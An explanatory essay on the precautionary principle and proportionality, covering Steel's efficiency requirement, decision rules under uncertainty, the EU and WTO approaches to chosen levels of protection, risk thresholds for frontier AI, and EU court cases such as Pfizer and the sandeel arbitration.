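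Precautions can also differ in who pays for them, but Steel's definition mentions only which one is less costly. Suppose households would pay for the filters (B) through their water bills, while the company that spilled the solvent would pay for the pipeline (C). B is cheaper in total, but households would prefer C. A regulator who removes C because of its higher total cost is counting a euro from a poor household the same as a euro from the company. A stricter rule would remove an option only if an alternative cost no group more. This avoids weighing one group's costs against another's but leaves more options on the list.

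Comparing precautions only by what the regulator spends leaves out the burdens they place on other people. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne discuss the use of the precautionary principle to exclude men who have sex with men from donating blood, on the ground that HIV is more common in this group. A blanket exclusion is probably cheaper for a blood service than assessing each donor's own risk, so it looks efficient if only the service's budget counts. But it also burdens the men it turns away, many of whom pose no unusual risk. Their version of the lexical model allows for "ethical catastrophes" as well as physical ones, so a sufficiently serious injustice would not simply be weighed against the price of testing. In Steel's terms, the injustice would belong in the consistency test, and the exclusion might fail that test before anyone compared costs.

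Finally, the effects of the precautions may have no common unit. If the pipeline drains a wetland and the filters don't, B still dominates because it is better on both money and wildlife. But if the pipeline costs only 3 million, the city has to decide whether 2 million euros a year is worth more than the wetland. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* gives a harder comparison, between saving the life of an 80-year-old and that of a 10-year-old. People may have no settled values on this question, rather than values they don't know well enough, in which case further surveys would not reveal an answer.

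Each added criterion makes dominance rarer, because one option dominates another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. When the criteria include money, wildlife, jobs and personal freedom, there may be no dominated options. Cost-benefit analysis can still rank every option because it puts a price on everything, but people who reject the prices have no reason to accept the ranking.

### The price of precaution

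Munthe thinks the efficiency requirement is meant to answer the objection that the precautionary principle demands unacceptable additional risks or opportunity costs (the benefits people forgo when they spend money on precautions). He accepts the requirement as a limit on which measures a version of the principle can justify. But his complaint about choosing between versions applies here too, because versions that set very different "prices of precaution" can all satisfy efficiency.

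Suppose that distilling a city's entire water supply would remove the last detectable trace of solvent, at a cost of 60 million euros a year. If the safety target is no detectable solvent, distillation is the only option that meets it, and therefore the cheapest. The city would then satisfy the efficiency requirement just as well as a city that chose a weaker target and met it with bottled water for 2 million. The requirement prevents a city from paying 9 million for protection it could get for 5 million, but not from buying far too much protection.

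The comparison with cost-benefit analysis, which also takes its values from outside, is a weaker defence here than it was for the harm condition. Once cost-benefit analysis has those values, it can show that 60 million is too much, whereas the efficiency requirement cannot show this for any target. Munthe proposes using an ethical theory of risk to determine when a high cost is justified, and he thinks Steel could add such a theory without giving up efficiency.

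Boyer also concludes that Steel's account isn't a decision rule that people could apply without value judgements. But he likes its gradualism, under which a medium harm might call for a small precaution and a greater harm for a greater one. This suggests that the safety target should become stricter as the possible harm becomes worse, but it doesn't settle how much stricter.

Boyer would have liked Steel to connect precaution with risk aversion. In his example, a risk-averse person accepts a certain loss of $1 to avoid a gamble with equal chances of losing and gaining $1,000. A city that pays 3 million more for B than for A similarly accepts a certain cost to reduce an uncertain harm. A theory of risk aversion could be used to determine how large a premium is reasonable. But the standard theory requires probabilities, so it would have to be extended to cases where they are unknown before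 it could be applied to the solvent. Boyer also asks how precaution relates to the traditional rules and finds no general answer in Steel's book.

### Do probabilities return through "effectiveness"?

Critics can object that efficiency depends on probabilities after all. Saying that B gives more protection than D means that B reduces the risk of cancer by more, and risk depends partly on probability. Scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment raise a related problem in *Reply to the opinion paper "The EU chemicals strategy for sustainability"* (2022). They discuss regulation based purely on hazard, which restricts a chemical because of its intrinsic properties, regardless of people's exposure to it. They argue that nobody can establish that such a rule is proportionate, because proportionality requires some quantification of the risk that the rule reduces.

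For some comparisons, an order is enough. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that someone who drinks a dose *x* of the solvent develops cancer. Nobody knows what *f* looks like. But if a larger dose is never safer than a smaller one, then

*x*_B < *x*_D implies *f*(*x*_B) ≤ *f*(*x*_D).

The city can rank the options by how much solvent each leaves in the water, without knowing whether the probability of cancer is one in a hundred or one in a million. Similarly, an arsenic limit of 5 parts per billion protects people at least as well as a limit of 10, whatever the probability of harm. So it is sometimes possible to compare the efficiency of measures without knowing the probabilities, but this doesn't refute the German scientists, because a ranking can't show that any of the measures is worth its burden.

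The reply works only when the measures reduce the same exposure. The objection still holds if the city has to choose between filtering the water and screening residents for early signs of cancer. These measures have no single dose to compare, so the city would need to know roughly how many deaths each would prevent.

It also succeeds when experts disagree about whether a remedy works at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for reasons that nobody fully understands. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. On one scientific opinion the treatment will save the lake, on another the lake will recover by itself, and on a third it will die regardless. The treatment would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the outcomes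 are as follows:

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Neither option is better in every column, so neither dominates. Two rules that need no probabilities select different options. The maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case, which is doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron acetate. The minimax regret rule compares each outcome with the best one achievable if the same opinion is correct, and selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding iron acetate and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule selects the treatment.

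Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst cases. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, but minimax regret also requires numbers for how much better one outcome is than another. If the harm to the animals were −7 instead of −5, the largest shortfall would be 7 for the treatment and 5 for doing nothing, so minimax regret would select doing nothing.

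Chisholm and Clarke also recommend "dual purpose" policies, which have another benefit even if they fail as precautions. Some measures against climate change, for instance, also solve local environmental problems. The dispute over effectiveness then matters less, because the second benefit offsets part of the cost whichever scientific opinion is correct.

### Cheap but fragile measures

A single rating for protection can hide the conditions under which a measure fails. Suppose the carbon filters work well in a normal year but are overwhelmed by floods, while the pipeline works in both conditions. A city that rated protection only in normal years would choose the cheaper filters without having checked how they perform in a flood. Cheap measures often have this problem because backup equipment and spare capacity cost money and seem wasteful until something goes wrong.

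The remedy is to rate each option under several scenarios before comparing costs:

| Option | Cost | Normal year | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 5 | High | Low |
| Pipeline | 9 | High | High |
| Filters and a reserve of clean water | 7 | High | High |

The filters alone no longer dominate the pipeline. If the city wants high protection in both scenarios, the cheapest option is the filters with a reserve. The city might not have considered this option without the exercise, which did not require it to estimate the probability of a flood.

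Steel mentions robust adaptive planning as an idea related to the precautionary principle. Planners using it test policies against many possible futures, look for one that does acceptably well across them, and revise it as they learn more. This fits well with Steel's account of scientific uncertainty, which, as Boyer reports, is the lack of a model whose predictions have been reliable enough for the task. When no single model is reliable enough, it makes sense to check a plan against several. Jan Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, goes further and argues that robustness is essential to precaution. He rejects purely decision-theoretic accounts of the principle and thinks that it also applies to how scientists build, evaluate and use their models.

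A demand for robustness can be excessive if it excludes every plan that might go badly in some unforeseen way. *Climate Change*, a paper from the University of Queensland, describes a compromise by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. They would permit a plan that is open to bad surprises if a fallback would keep the loss below the return expected without surprises. If a project should return 10 million euros without surprises, a fallback that limits the loss to 4 million is good enough, but one that limits it to 15 million isn't. A pilot project can serve as a fallback because it may reveal the hazards before anyone has much to lose. The rule still requires an estimate of the return in foreseen conditions and confidence that the fallback will work in unforeseen ones.

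Scenario checks also require judgement. A plan that succeeds in 80 of 100 scenarios has an 80 per cent chance of success only if the scenarios are equally likely and cover everything that could happen. An opponent of any cheap measure can also keep inventing scenarios until the measure fails. One way to limit this is to apply the knowledge condition from the version of the precautionary principle being used to the scenarios as well. If the city required a scientifically plausible mechanism before it treated the solvent as a threat, it can require one before it pays for protection against a particular kind of flood.

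## Should a precaution be proportionate to the risk or to the chosen level of protection?

The city with solvent in its water had to decide how much protection it wanted before it could choose between bottled water and carbon filters. The European Commission left that kind of decision to politicians and judged a measure against the level they chose, whereas Steel and many other writers on precaution judge it against the severity and plausibility of the threat. The two standards often agree, because politicians usually want more protection from worse threats, but a measure can meet one and fail the other.

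### Twenty-five million euros per death

Suppose a hazard kills 30 people a year in a country of 10 million, or 3 per million. The government's chosen level of protection is 1 death per million, or 10 deaths a year. The cheapest measure that reaches this level costs 500 million euros a year and prevents 20 deaths, or 25 million euros per death prevented.

This measure meets the Commission's standard, since nothing cheaper gives the required protection. To apply the other standard, the government needs some limit on what a given reduction in risk may cost. Suppose it will pay at most 5 million euros to prevent a death. (Steel puts no price on a life, so this is a cost-benefit analyst's version of his idea, but every version needs some point at which the burden is too great for the threat.) A measure X then passes the first standard if *r*(X) ≤ *L* and the second if

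*c*(X) / *d*(X) ≤ *v*,

where *r* is the remaining risk, *L* the chosen level, *c* the cost, *d* the number of deaths prevented and *v* the limit of 5 million. A milder measure reverses both results:

| | Strict measure | Mild measure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost (million euros) | 500 | 40 |
| Deaths prevented | 20 | 12 |
| Remaining deaths per million | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cost per death prevented (million euros) | 25 | 3.3 |
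| Reaches the chosen level? | Yes | No |
| Within the limit of 5 million? | No | Yes |

The average of 25 million also understates the disagreement, because moving from the mild measure to the strict one costs 460 million more and prevents 8 more deaths, or 57.5 million for each additional death prevented.

A chosen level can be too lax as well as too strict. Suppose another hazard kills 0.8 people per million, or 8 in a country of 10 million, and a warning label that costs 1 million euros a year would prevent 6 of those deaths. The hazard is already below the chosen level, so under a standard based on that level the government has no reason to require the label, even though it is cheap for the number of deaths it would prevent.

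The best argument for comparing the burden with the risk is that money spent on one hazard isn't available for others. If other measures can prevent one death for every 5 million euros spent, 500 million would prevent 100 deaths instead of 20. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues more generally that controlling poorly understood, low-level risks uses up resources that could often do more against large and familiar ones (Majone (2002), in *What Price Safety*). The argument is weaker when the government can't redirect the money, for example when the savings go to a manufacturer that avoids an expensive redesign.

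Judging a precaution against the chosen level of protection has an advantage when a small group bears most of the risk. If all 30 deaths occur among 10,000 people who live near a factory, each of them has a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying from it every year. The cost per death prevented is the same as before, so a test based only on that figure does not account for how concentrated the risk is. A government can account for this by defining its level as the most risk any one person should have to bear.

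### Zero risk and total bans

The Commission restricted the use of the chosen level of protection by saying that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk, which it said rarely exists. Majone's account of how regulators set limits for toxic substances shows why a regulator aiming at zero risk could keep tightening those limits indefinitely. Scientists usually have to extrapolate from animals given high doses to people exposed to low ones. In some models, doses below a threshold are harmless, but in others every dose carries some risk, so only zero exposure gives zero risk. A regulator who always chooses the more cautious assumption can also rely on data from the most sensitive species, then strain, then individual animal. As instruments improve, chemists also find traces where they previously found nothing.

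Yet the Commission accepted that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. This doesn't mean aiming for zero risk, because a ban may be needed to meet a less strict target. If the chosen level is 1 death per million and the tightest workable restriction leaves 2, only a ban will meet it. A ban can also be needed when nobody knows how the risk falls as exposure falls, because the authority can't tell whether a partial restriction would be enough. Even a ban may leave some risk, since people will use substitutes that can carry risks of their own.

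Von Schomberg (2006) warns in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges* that categorical bans can also jeopardise the learning process, because nobody gains experience with a banned product. He still allows for bans in individual cases, such as the EU's withdrawal of certain antibiotics from animal feed.

The Commission also told authorities to consider delayed harm as well as immediate harm when they judge proportionality. Some effects appear 10 or 20 years after exposure, or in later generations, but an authority can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure. A measure may therefore be proportionate even if it prevents no deaths in its first decade.

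### The adjustable peg

If a government may choose any level of protection, it can make almost any measure proportionate. For example, a government that wants to keep out an imported food can set its level at 0.1 deaths per million instead of 1, and then point out that only a ban achieves it. Majone calls the chosen level "an adjustable peg" that can justify any measure and make risk analysis superfluous.

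Majone's main example is aflatoxins, carcinogens found in peanuts and other farm products. In the late 1990s the Commission proposed a limit of 2 parts per billion for the B₁ type, while the international guideline was equivalent to 9. According to the expert studies he cites, the stricter limit would prevent 1.4 liver cancer deaths a year per billion people, or less than one a year in the EU, where the disease killed about 33,000 people annually. World Bank economists estimated that it would reduce exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts from nine African countries to the EU by 64 per cent, or about 700 million dollars a year. On these figures, African exporters would lose at least 700 million dollars in sales for every death prevented in Europe.

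The export figure was a forecast, and the economists Bo Xiong and John Beghin later found no significant effect on African groundnut exports. Farmers also lose less than the value of the lost sales, because they can grow other crops or sell elsewhere, though Majone thinks that dependence on European markets made this difficult. But even if the cost was a tenth of the forecast, the limit would fail any ordinary test that compares burden with risk. It passes the Commission's standard if Europeans have chosen a level of protection that strict, because no looser limit gives the same protection. Majone adds that the Commission's examination of costs and benefits does little to help African farmers, because it refers to the overall cost "to the Community".

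Von Schomberg defends the chosen level as the reference point. He argues that states have the right to set it with or without the precautionary principle, and that the principle only changes how they may act when the science is uncertain. He also thinks that words such as "serious" can't replace it, because people would then have to argue about how serious is serious enough. That is a fair objection to a vague version of the second standard, and Steel's trouble with "catastrophic" supports it.

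But the chosen level is often just as vague. Von Schomberg acknowledges that governments rarely quantify it and that the EU treaty requires only a "high" level of protection, which need not be the highest technically possible. Nobody can show that a measure goes further than "high" requires. A strict but exact level constrains regulators more effectively than a vague one, because a critic can at least look for a less burdensome way of achieving it.

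### Which estimates are missing?

Comparing a precaution with the risk requires an estimate of the risk, which regulators often lack. But Majone argues that probabilities are never wholly unknown. If we had no idea which of several possibilities was true, we would have to treat them as equally likely, and that would give each a probability.

This is a poor basis for policy because the answer depends on how people list the possibilities. Suppose the strict measure prevents two thirds of the deaths the hazard causes. If the hazard kills either nobody or 30 people a year, and we treat these as equally likely, the measure prevents 10 deaths on average, at 50 million euros each. If somebody adds a third possibility, that the hazard kills 600, the average rises to (0 + 20 + 400)/3 = 140 deaths prevented, at about 3.6 million each. The measure now passes the test, although nobody has learned anything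 about the hazard.

Majone's suggestion of comparative risk assessment is more useful. Scientists who can't quantify the danger of two chemicals can often judge which is worse at the doses workers receive. If the government already restricts the less dangerous one, it has a reason to accept at least a similar burden for the other.

The first standard, the Commission's, also requires estimates, because a government can't show that a measure brings deaths down to 1 per million without knowing roughly how many there are. It spares the government only from deciding what preventing a death is worth. The second standard is sometimes easier to apply. If scientists think the hazard kills between 10 and 60 people a year, the strict measure costs between 12.5 and 75 million euros per death prevented, which is above the limit of 5 million throughout the range. But between 3 and 20 deaths would remain,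 so the government can't tell whether the measure achieves its chosen level of 10.

Majone prefers to calculate expected losses, but he allows one exception. The calculation does not work if a possible loss has no upper bound, and he accepts that precaution may be useful against serious and irreversible damage.

### The WTO's appropriate level of protection

Trade law partly addresses the problem that a government can adjust its chosen level of protection to justify a measure. The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food, pests and disease. It uses the term "appropriate level of protection" for the level of protection that a member chooses.

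Under Article 5.4, members "should" take into account the objective of minimising negative effects on trade when they choose their level of protection. This wording is weak, and a government that has considered trade can still choose a very strict level. Article 5.6 limits the measure itself, which may not restrict trade more than the chosen level requires, taking technical and economic feasibility into account. To win under Article 5.6, a complaining country has to identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and restricts trade significantly less.

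Suppose the hazard in the earlier example is a contaminant in imported food, the strict measure is an import ban, and the mild one is testing at the border. An exporting country could complain that testing prevents 12 of the 20 deaths for less than a tenth of the cost. It would lose, because testing leaves 1.8 deaths per million and the chosen level is 1. It could win by showing that heating the food before export would also reduce deaths to 1 per million. So Article 5.6 prevents a government from restricting trade more than its chosen level of protection requires, but not from choosing an extravagant level.

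The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled on Australia's ban on fresh Canadian salmon in 1998. It held that a member need not express its level of protection as a number, but must make it precise enough for Article 5.6 to be applied. If the level is too vague, the judges may infer it from the measure the member actually uses. The Appellate Body also accepted that a member may choose zero risk as its level, so the Commission's guidelines are stricter on this point than WTO law.

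A government must still show that there is a risk to reduce. Majone recounts that the EU lost the dispute over beef treated with growth hormones mainly because it had not based its ban on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that the impossibility of proving a substance harmless is not in itself a risk of the relevant kind. A government therefore cannot act against a purely theoretical danger, however strict its chosen level of protection, but it can still impose a large burden if it has modest evidence of a small risk.

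### Who has chosen a level for AI?

Regulators in some dangerous industries express the chosen level of protection as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these figures, operators are expected to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The British approach combines the two standards, because the upper limit applies whatever the cost, but the cost of reducing the risk further is considered below that limit.

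No public authority has chosen a comparable figure for frontier AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems and finds that no major jurisdiction has set one. Choosing a rate will be harder than it was for aircraft, because many uses of AI have no accident record and no consensus on how much failure people will tolerate. Some laws contain a training compute threshold, but this determines which models a rule covers, not how much risk is acceptable.

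AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to help novices make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect other factors that determine the risk, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Capability thresholds also make safeguards harder to justify as proportionate, because nobody has said how much harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

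The EU has asked developers to say what they consider acceptable. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. A voluntary code sets out one way to comply. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company that signs must:

- define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including one that the model has not reached, or use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk;
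- explain why these criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable;
- add a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail;
- proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable;
- send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

The company proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the regulator reviews its reasons. In the Communication, by contrast, that level is a political decision. Majone worried that a government might set the level too strictly to protect its farmers, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to set it too loosely. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

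AI companies know more than regulators about their models, which is a good reason to have them propose criteria. But their proposals have often been too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer promised not to tolerate "severe harm" but did not define it. The paper recommended that the developer state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that the EU's requirements leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that the results are difficult to compare.

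### Numerical thresholds for AI

The call for numbers is partly a reaction to earlier promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers made safety commitments, and 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces efforts to define intolerable AI risks to that summit, but finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with biological weapons, are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

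*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits on misuse on expected harm. Analysts would choose representative scenarios, estimate the harm that would occur without AI, and then estimate how much a model adds, using indicators such as its benchmark scores. In simplified form, the added harm is

Σ (*n*₁ − *n*₀) × *h*,

where, for each scenario, *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the expected numbers of attacks per year without and with the model, and *h* is the average harm per attack. If a model would raise the number of successful ransomware attacks from 1,000 to 1,100 a year and each costs its victim 200,000 euros, the added harm is 20 million euros. A regulator could compare this with a limit of, say, 50 million.

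The choice of baseline can determine whether a release stays below the limit. Suppose a company releases five models in succession, and each adds 20 million euros of harm compared with the previous one. Every release is below the limit, but together they add 100 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and observe that developers use different baselines, including their own earlier models and those of competitors. A regulator could prevent this buildup by measuring each release against a world without such models.

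Biological weapons are the harder case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds too little evidence about them to support a numerical limit. Choosing an acceptable number of expected deaths wouldn't solve the problem of missing estimates, because nobody could tell whether a model exceeded that number.

Expert judgement can supply rough figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for all 24, and above 10 per cent for five, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. If a government's chosen level of protection allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000, a 5 per cent estimate could be a hundred times too high and the true risk would still be five times the permitted level. Rough estimates may therefore be enough to show that the present risk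 is unacceptable. They are less useful for choosing a remedy, because they concern AI in general and don't show how much a rule for a particular model would reduce the risk.

### Deployments that are hard to reverse

In November 2026 the European Commission's independent ethics advisers and its chief scientific advisers published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They recommend that lower-risk uses of AI proceed faster, and say that deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

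This is the second standard, in which the response varies with the threat. The advisers call safety and security "absolute prerequisites", which would mean zero risk if taken literally, but they also ask for a proportionate, risk-based approach. Their summary contains no proposed numerical level.

Reversibility is a useful criterion because a regulator can often judge it without knowing the probability of harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it when a danger appears. But if the company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't retrieve the copies. The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to an unacceptable risk, but these would come too late for a published model. The safety margin for such a model must therefore be large enough at release to cover dangers that people discover afterwards.

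## How do courts decide whether a precaution is suitable, necessary and balanced?

EU judges don't have to choose between the chosen level of protection and the risk as the standard for a precaution, because their test uses both. The three-step proportionality test applies to EU measures of every kind, from farm quotas to chemical bans. To pass, a measure must be:

- suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim;
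- necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well;
- balanced, meaning that its burden is not excessive for its benefit.

Suppose a government bans a drain cleaner because small children keep swallowing it. The ban is suitable because it keeps the product out of homes. It is unnecessary if a childproof cap would prevent just as many poisonings. If caps would prevent only 90% of them, the ban is necessary to prevent the other 10%. To decide whether the ban is balanced, judges then have to consider whether preventing those poisonings justifies taking the product away from everyone else.

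When judges consider necessity, they take the aim as given, much as the Commission did with the chosen level of protection. They can ask whether achieving the aim is worth the burden when they consider balance. The earlier measure that cost 25 million euros per death prevented would pass the necessity step but could still fail the balance step.

### Who has to show what?

A company that challenges an EU measure normally has to show why the measure is unlawful. But the institution that adopted it must have assessed the risk scientifically and given reasons for acting. A member state that restricts imports from another member state, however, has to justify its exception to free trade.

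Where the science is complex, EU judges intervene only if the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. An error is manifest if the evidence makes the institution's assessment implausible, so a company can't succeed just by showing that a different assessment is equally plausible. Similarly, judges find a measure disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The Court of Justice applied this standard in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld an EU ban on growth hormones for livestock. It added that the aim could justify even substantial financial losses for some businesses.

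Courts show this restraint partly because judges aren't scientists. A judge who preferred one group of experts to another would be replacing the regulator's assessment with a less informed one. The EU treaties also give political choices, including how much risk to accept, to institutions that are accountable for them.

The first reason for judicial restraint applies to only part of the test. Judges may be poorly placed to decide how bacteria become resistant to a drug, but they don't need scientific training to decide whether a company is bearing an unfair burden. Restraint on the question of burden has to rest on the political argument, which is stronger for a law that elected representatives have debated than for a technical decision by officials.

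Judges defer less to an institution on how it reached its decision than on which measure it chose. They check that it got the facts right, examined all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, and explained its conclusion. An institution can therefore lose a case even if the judges have no view on whether its measure was too strict.

### How uncertainty changes each step

To show that a precaution is suitable, a regulator needs only a credible account of how it could help, because nobody can demonstrate that a ban will reduce a harm that scientists cannot yet measure.

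Uncertainty has a greater effect on necessity. Suppose farmers use a feed additive that may breed drug-resistant bacteria, and its manufacturer proposes halving the dose instead of banning it. Scientists have three hypotheses about how resistance depends on the dose:

| Hypothesis | Risk removed by halving the dose | Risk removed by a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Only doses above half the present one breed resistance | All | All |
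| The risk is proportional to the dose | Half | All |
| Even a tiny dose carries the full risk | None | All |

Halving the dose works as well as a ban only if the first hypothesis is correct. To show that a milder measure M is as effective as a strict measure S, the manufacturer would need

*e*(M, *h*) ≥ *e*(S, *h*) for every hypothesis *h* that scientists can't exclude,

where *e* is the share of the risk that a measure removes. The less scientists know, the more hypotheses remain, and the harder this condition is to meet. Poor evidence can therefore make the strictest measure easier to defend, even though many people would expect proportionality to work the other way.

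The manufacturer can get around this in two ways. It can propose a measure that removes at least as much of the same exposure as the ban would, such as heating the feed if heat reliably destroys the additive. Or it can argue that the milder measure reaches the chosen level of protection. If that level allows some risk, the measure doesn't have to match a total ban, but the manufacturer then has to estimate the remaining risk, which is usually unknown.

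When a court weighs a precaution's burden against its benefit, the burden is often fairly clear but the benefit is not. If the court can't estimate the probability of harm, it tends to look at how serious the harm could be. The European Commission reminded authorities that, under EU case law, protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. A serious threat to health will therefore usually outweigh a company's losses, unless the evidence for the threat is very weak.

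This makes the minimum standard of evidence important. The case note *Precautionary principle* explains that an EU institution may not take a "purely hypothetical" approach to risk. Without that limit, a regulator could invent a danger and then use the lack of knowledge about it to reject every milder measure as unproven.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

The leading case on precaution and proportionality is the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (*Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo*, 2002). It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors wanted to keep for patients whose infections resisted other antibiotics. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance on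 to bacteria that infect people.

Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in early 1998, and the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. According to *Precautionary principle*, the committee concluded in July that the additive posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. But it sympathised with Denmark's concern and said that a full risk assessment was not yet possible. In December the Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU.

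Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court with the support of two Spanish associations of pig and cattle farmers. It first asked the court to suspend the ban until the case was decided. According to a 1999 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge refused. He found that a transfer of resistance could not be ruled out, and that the consequences would be very serious because some medicines might no longer work against certain bacteria. His order was interim and applied only until the case was decided.

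In their final judgment on 11 September 2002, the judges dismissed Pfizer's application, as Times Higher Education (2002) reported. According to a summary from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), they rejected Pfizer's claims that the Council had misapplied the precautionary principle, made errors in assessing and managing the risk, failed to give adequate reasons, and breached the company's legitimate expectations.

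The committee's opinion was Pfizer's best evidence. The judges held that the Council was not bound by it, because scientific advisers have expertise but no political responsibility. But an institution that departs from such an opinion must give specific reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The Council had done so by drawing on the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in animals and experimental evidence that bacteria could pass the resistance on. They had not established how often this happened in people or whether it made patients' infections harder to treat.

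The Council and the committee disagreed less about biology than it might seem. The Council could accept most of the committee's findings and still reach a different decision, because a risk that isn't immediate may become serious later, and resistance can be hard to reverse once it has spread. Whether the data "justify" a ban is also partly a political question.

The obvious milder measure was to leave virginiamycin on the market while research and monitoring continued, but this would have been less effective if resistance had spread in the meantime. Another was to reduce the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine, a major cause of resistance. That would have been worth doing anyway, but it would not have addressed the possible source on farms.

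The Council had a strong case that its measure was balanced because the additive was useful but not essential. Farmers could raise animals without it, though at a higher cost, and Sweden had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. The judges regarded cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality, and they did not find the losses to Pfizer and the farmers excessive given the threat to public health.

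The outcome seems reasonable, but the necessity step had little effect on it. Once the judges had accepted that the risk was real enough to act on and that nobody could measure it, they were likely to reject any option that kept virginiamycin in feed. They applied most of their scrutiny earlier, when they examined whether the Council had a proper scientific basis and good reasons for departing from its advisers' opinion.

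### The sandeel arbitration

An arbitration between the EU and the United Kingdom shows that a government can lose on proportionality even when the arbitrators accept its science and its aim. Sandeels are small fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat. Fishing boats, many of them Danish, also catch them for fishmeal and fish oil. In March 2024, the British and Scottish governments, in separate decisions, closed English and Scottish waters in the North Sea to sandeel fishing. The closures applied to boats of every nationality, but EU boats had about 97 per cent of the sandeel quota.

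The EU challenged the closures under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed its relations with the United Kingdom since Brexit. Three arbitrators decided the case in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025). They did not apply the three-step test of EU law. The agreement only requires each side to "have regard to" certain principles when managing its fisheries, including applying proportionate measures.

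The United Kingdom argued that a government which had considered proportionality in good faith could then adopt a disproportionate measure. The EU argued that the principle also had to shape the measure itself. The arbitrators took a middle position, holding that a government must assess how far its measure is proportionate and take the answer seriously, but may depart from that answer if it has reasons.

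The arbitrators also treated the steps differently from EU judges. Both sides agreed that a measure is suitable if it is "not incapable of contributing to the objective", and the EU accepted that the closures met this test. The arbitrators did not require the closures to be the least restrictive option, though they found a comparison with alternatives useful. They also did not require the benefits to exceed the costs, partly because seabirds and lost income are hard to compare. But a measure's proportionality becomes more doubtful the further the harm exceeds the benefit.

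#### The scientific basis

The agreement requires each side to base its fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice". The arbitrators interpreted "available" to include advice that a government could reasonably have obtained, so it can't plead ignorance of advice that a simple enquiry would have uncovered. They then looked for a rational or objective relationship between the advice and the measure. An opponent can win on this point by showing that the advice is too flawed to count as the best available, without producing better advice or building a rival computer model.

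For England, government scientists had used a model of the North Sea ecosystem alongside a review of existing research. The model predicted that closing all UK waters would increase the total mass of seabirds by 7 per cent in about ten years. The EU objected that the model overstated how many sandeels the fishing fleet killed, grouped different kinds of seabird together, and did not account for where predators feed. The arbitrators agreed that 7 per cent was probably too high. With a lower estimate of sandeels killed by fishing, the figure could fall to 4 per cent. They still accepted the scientists' advice, because ecosystem models always have flaws and this one's results were broadly consistent with the published research.

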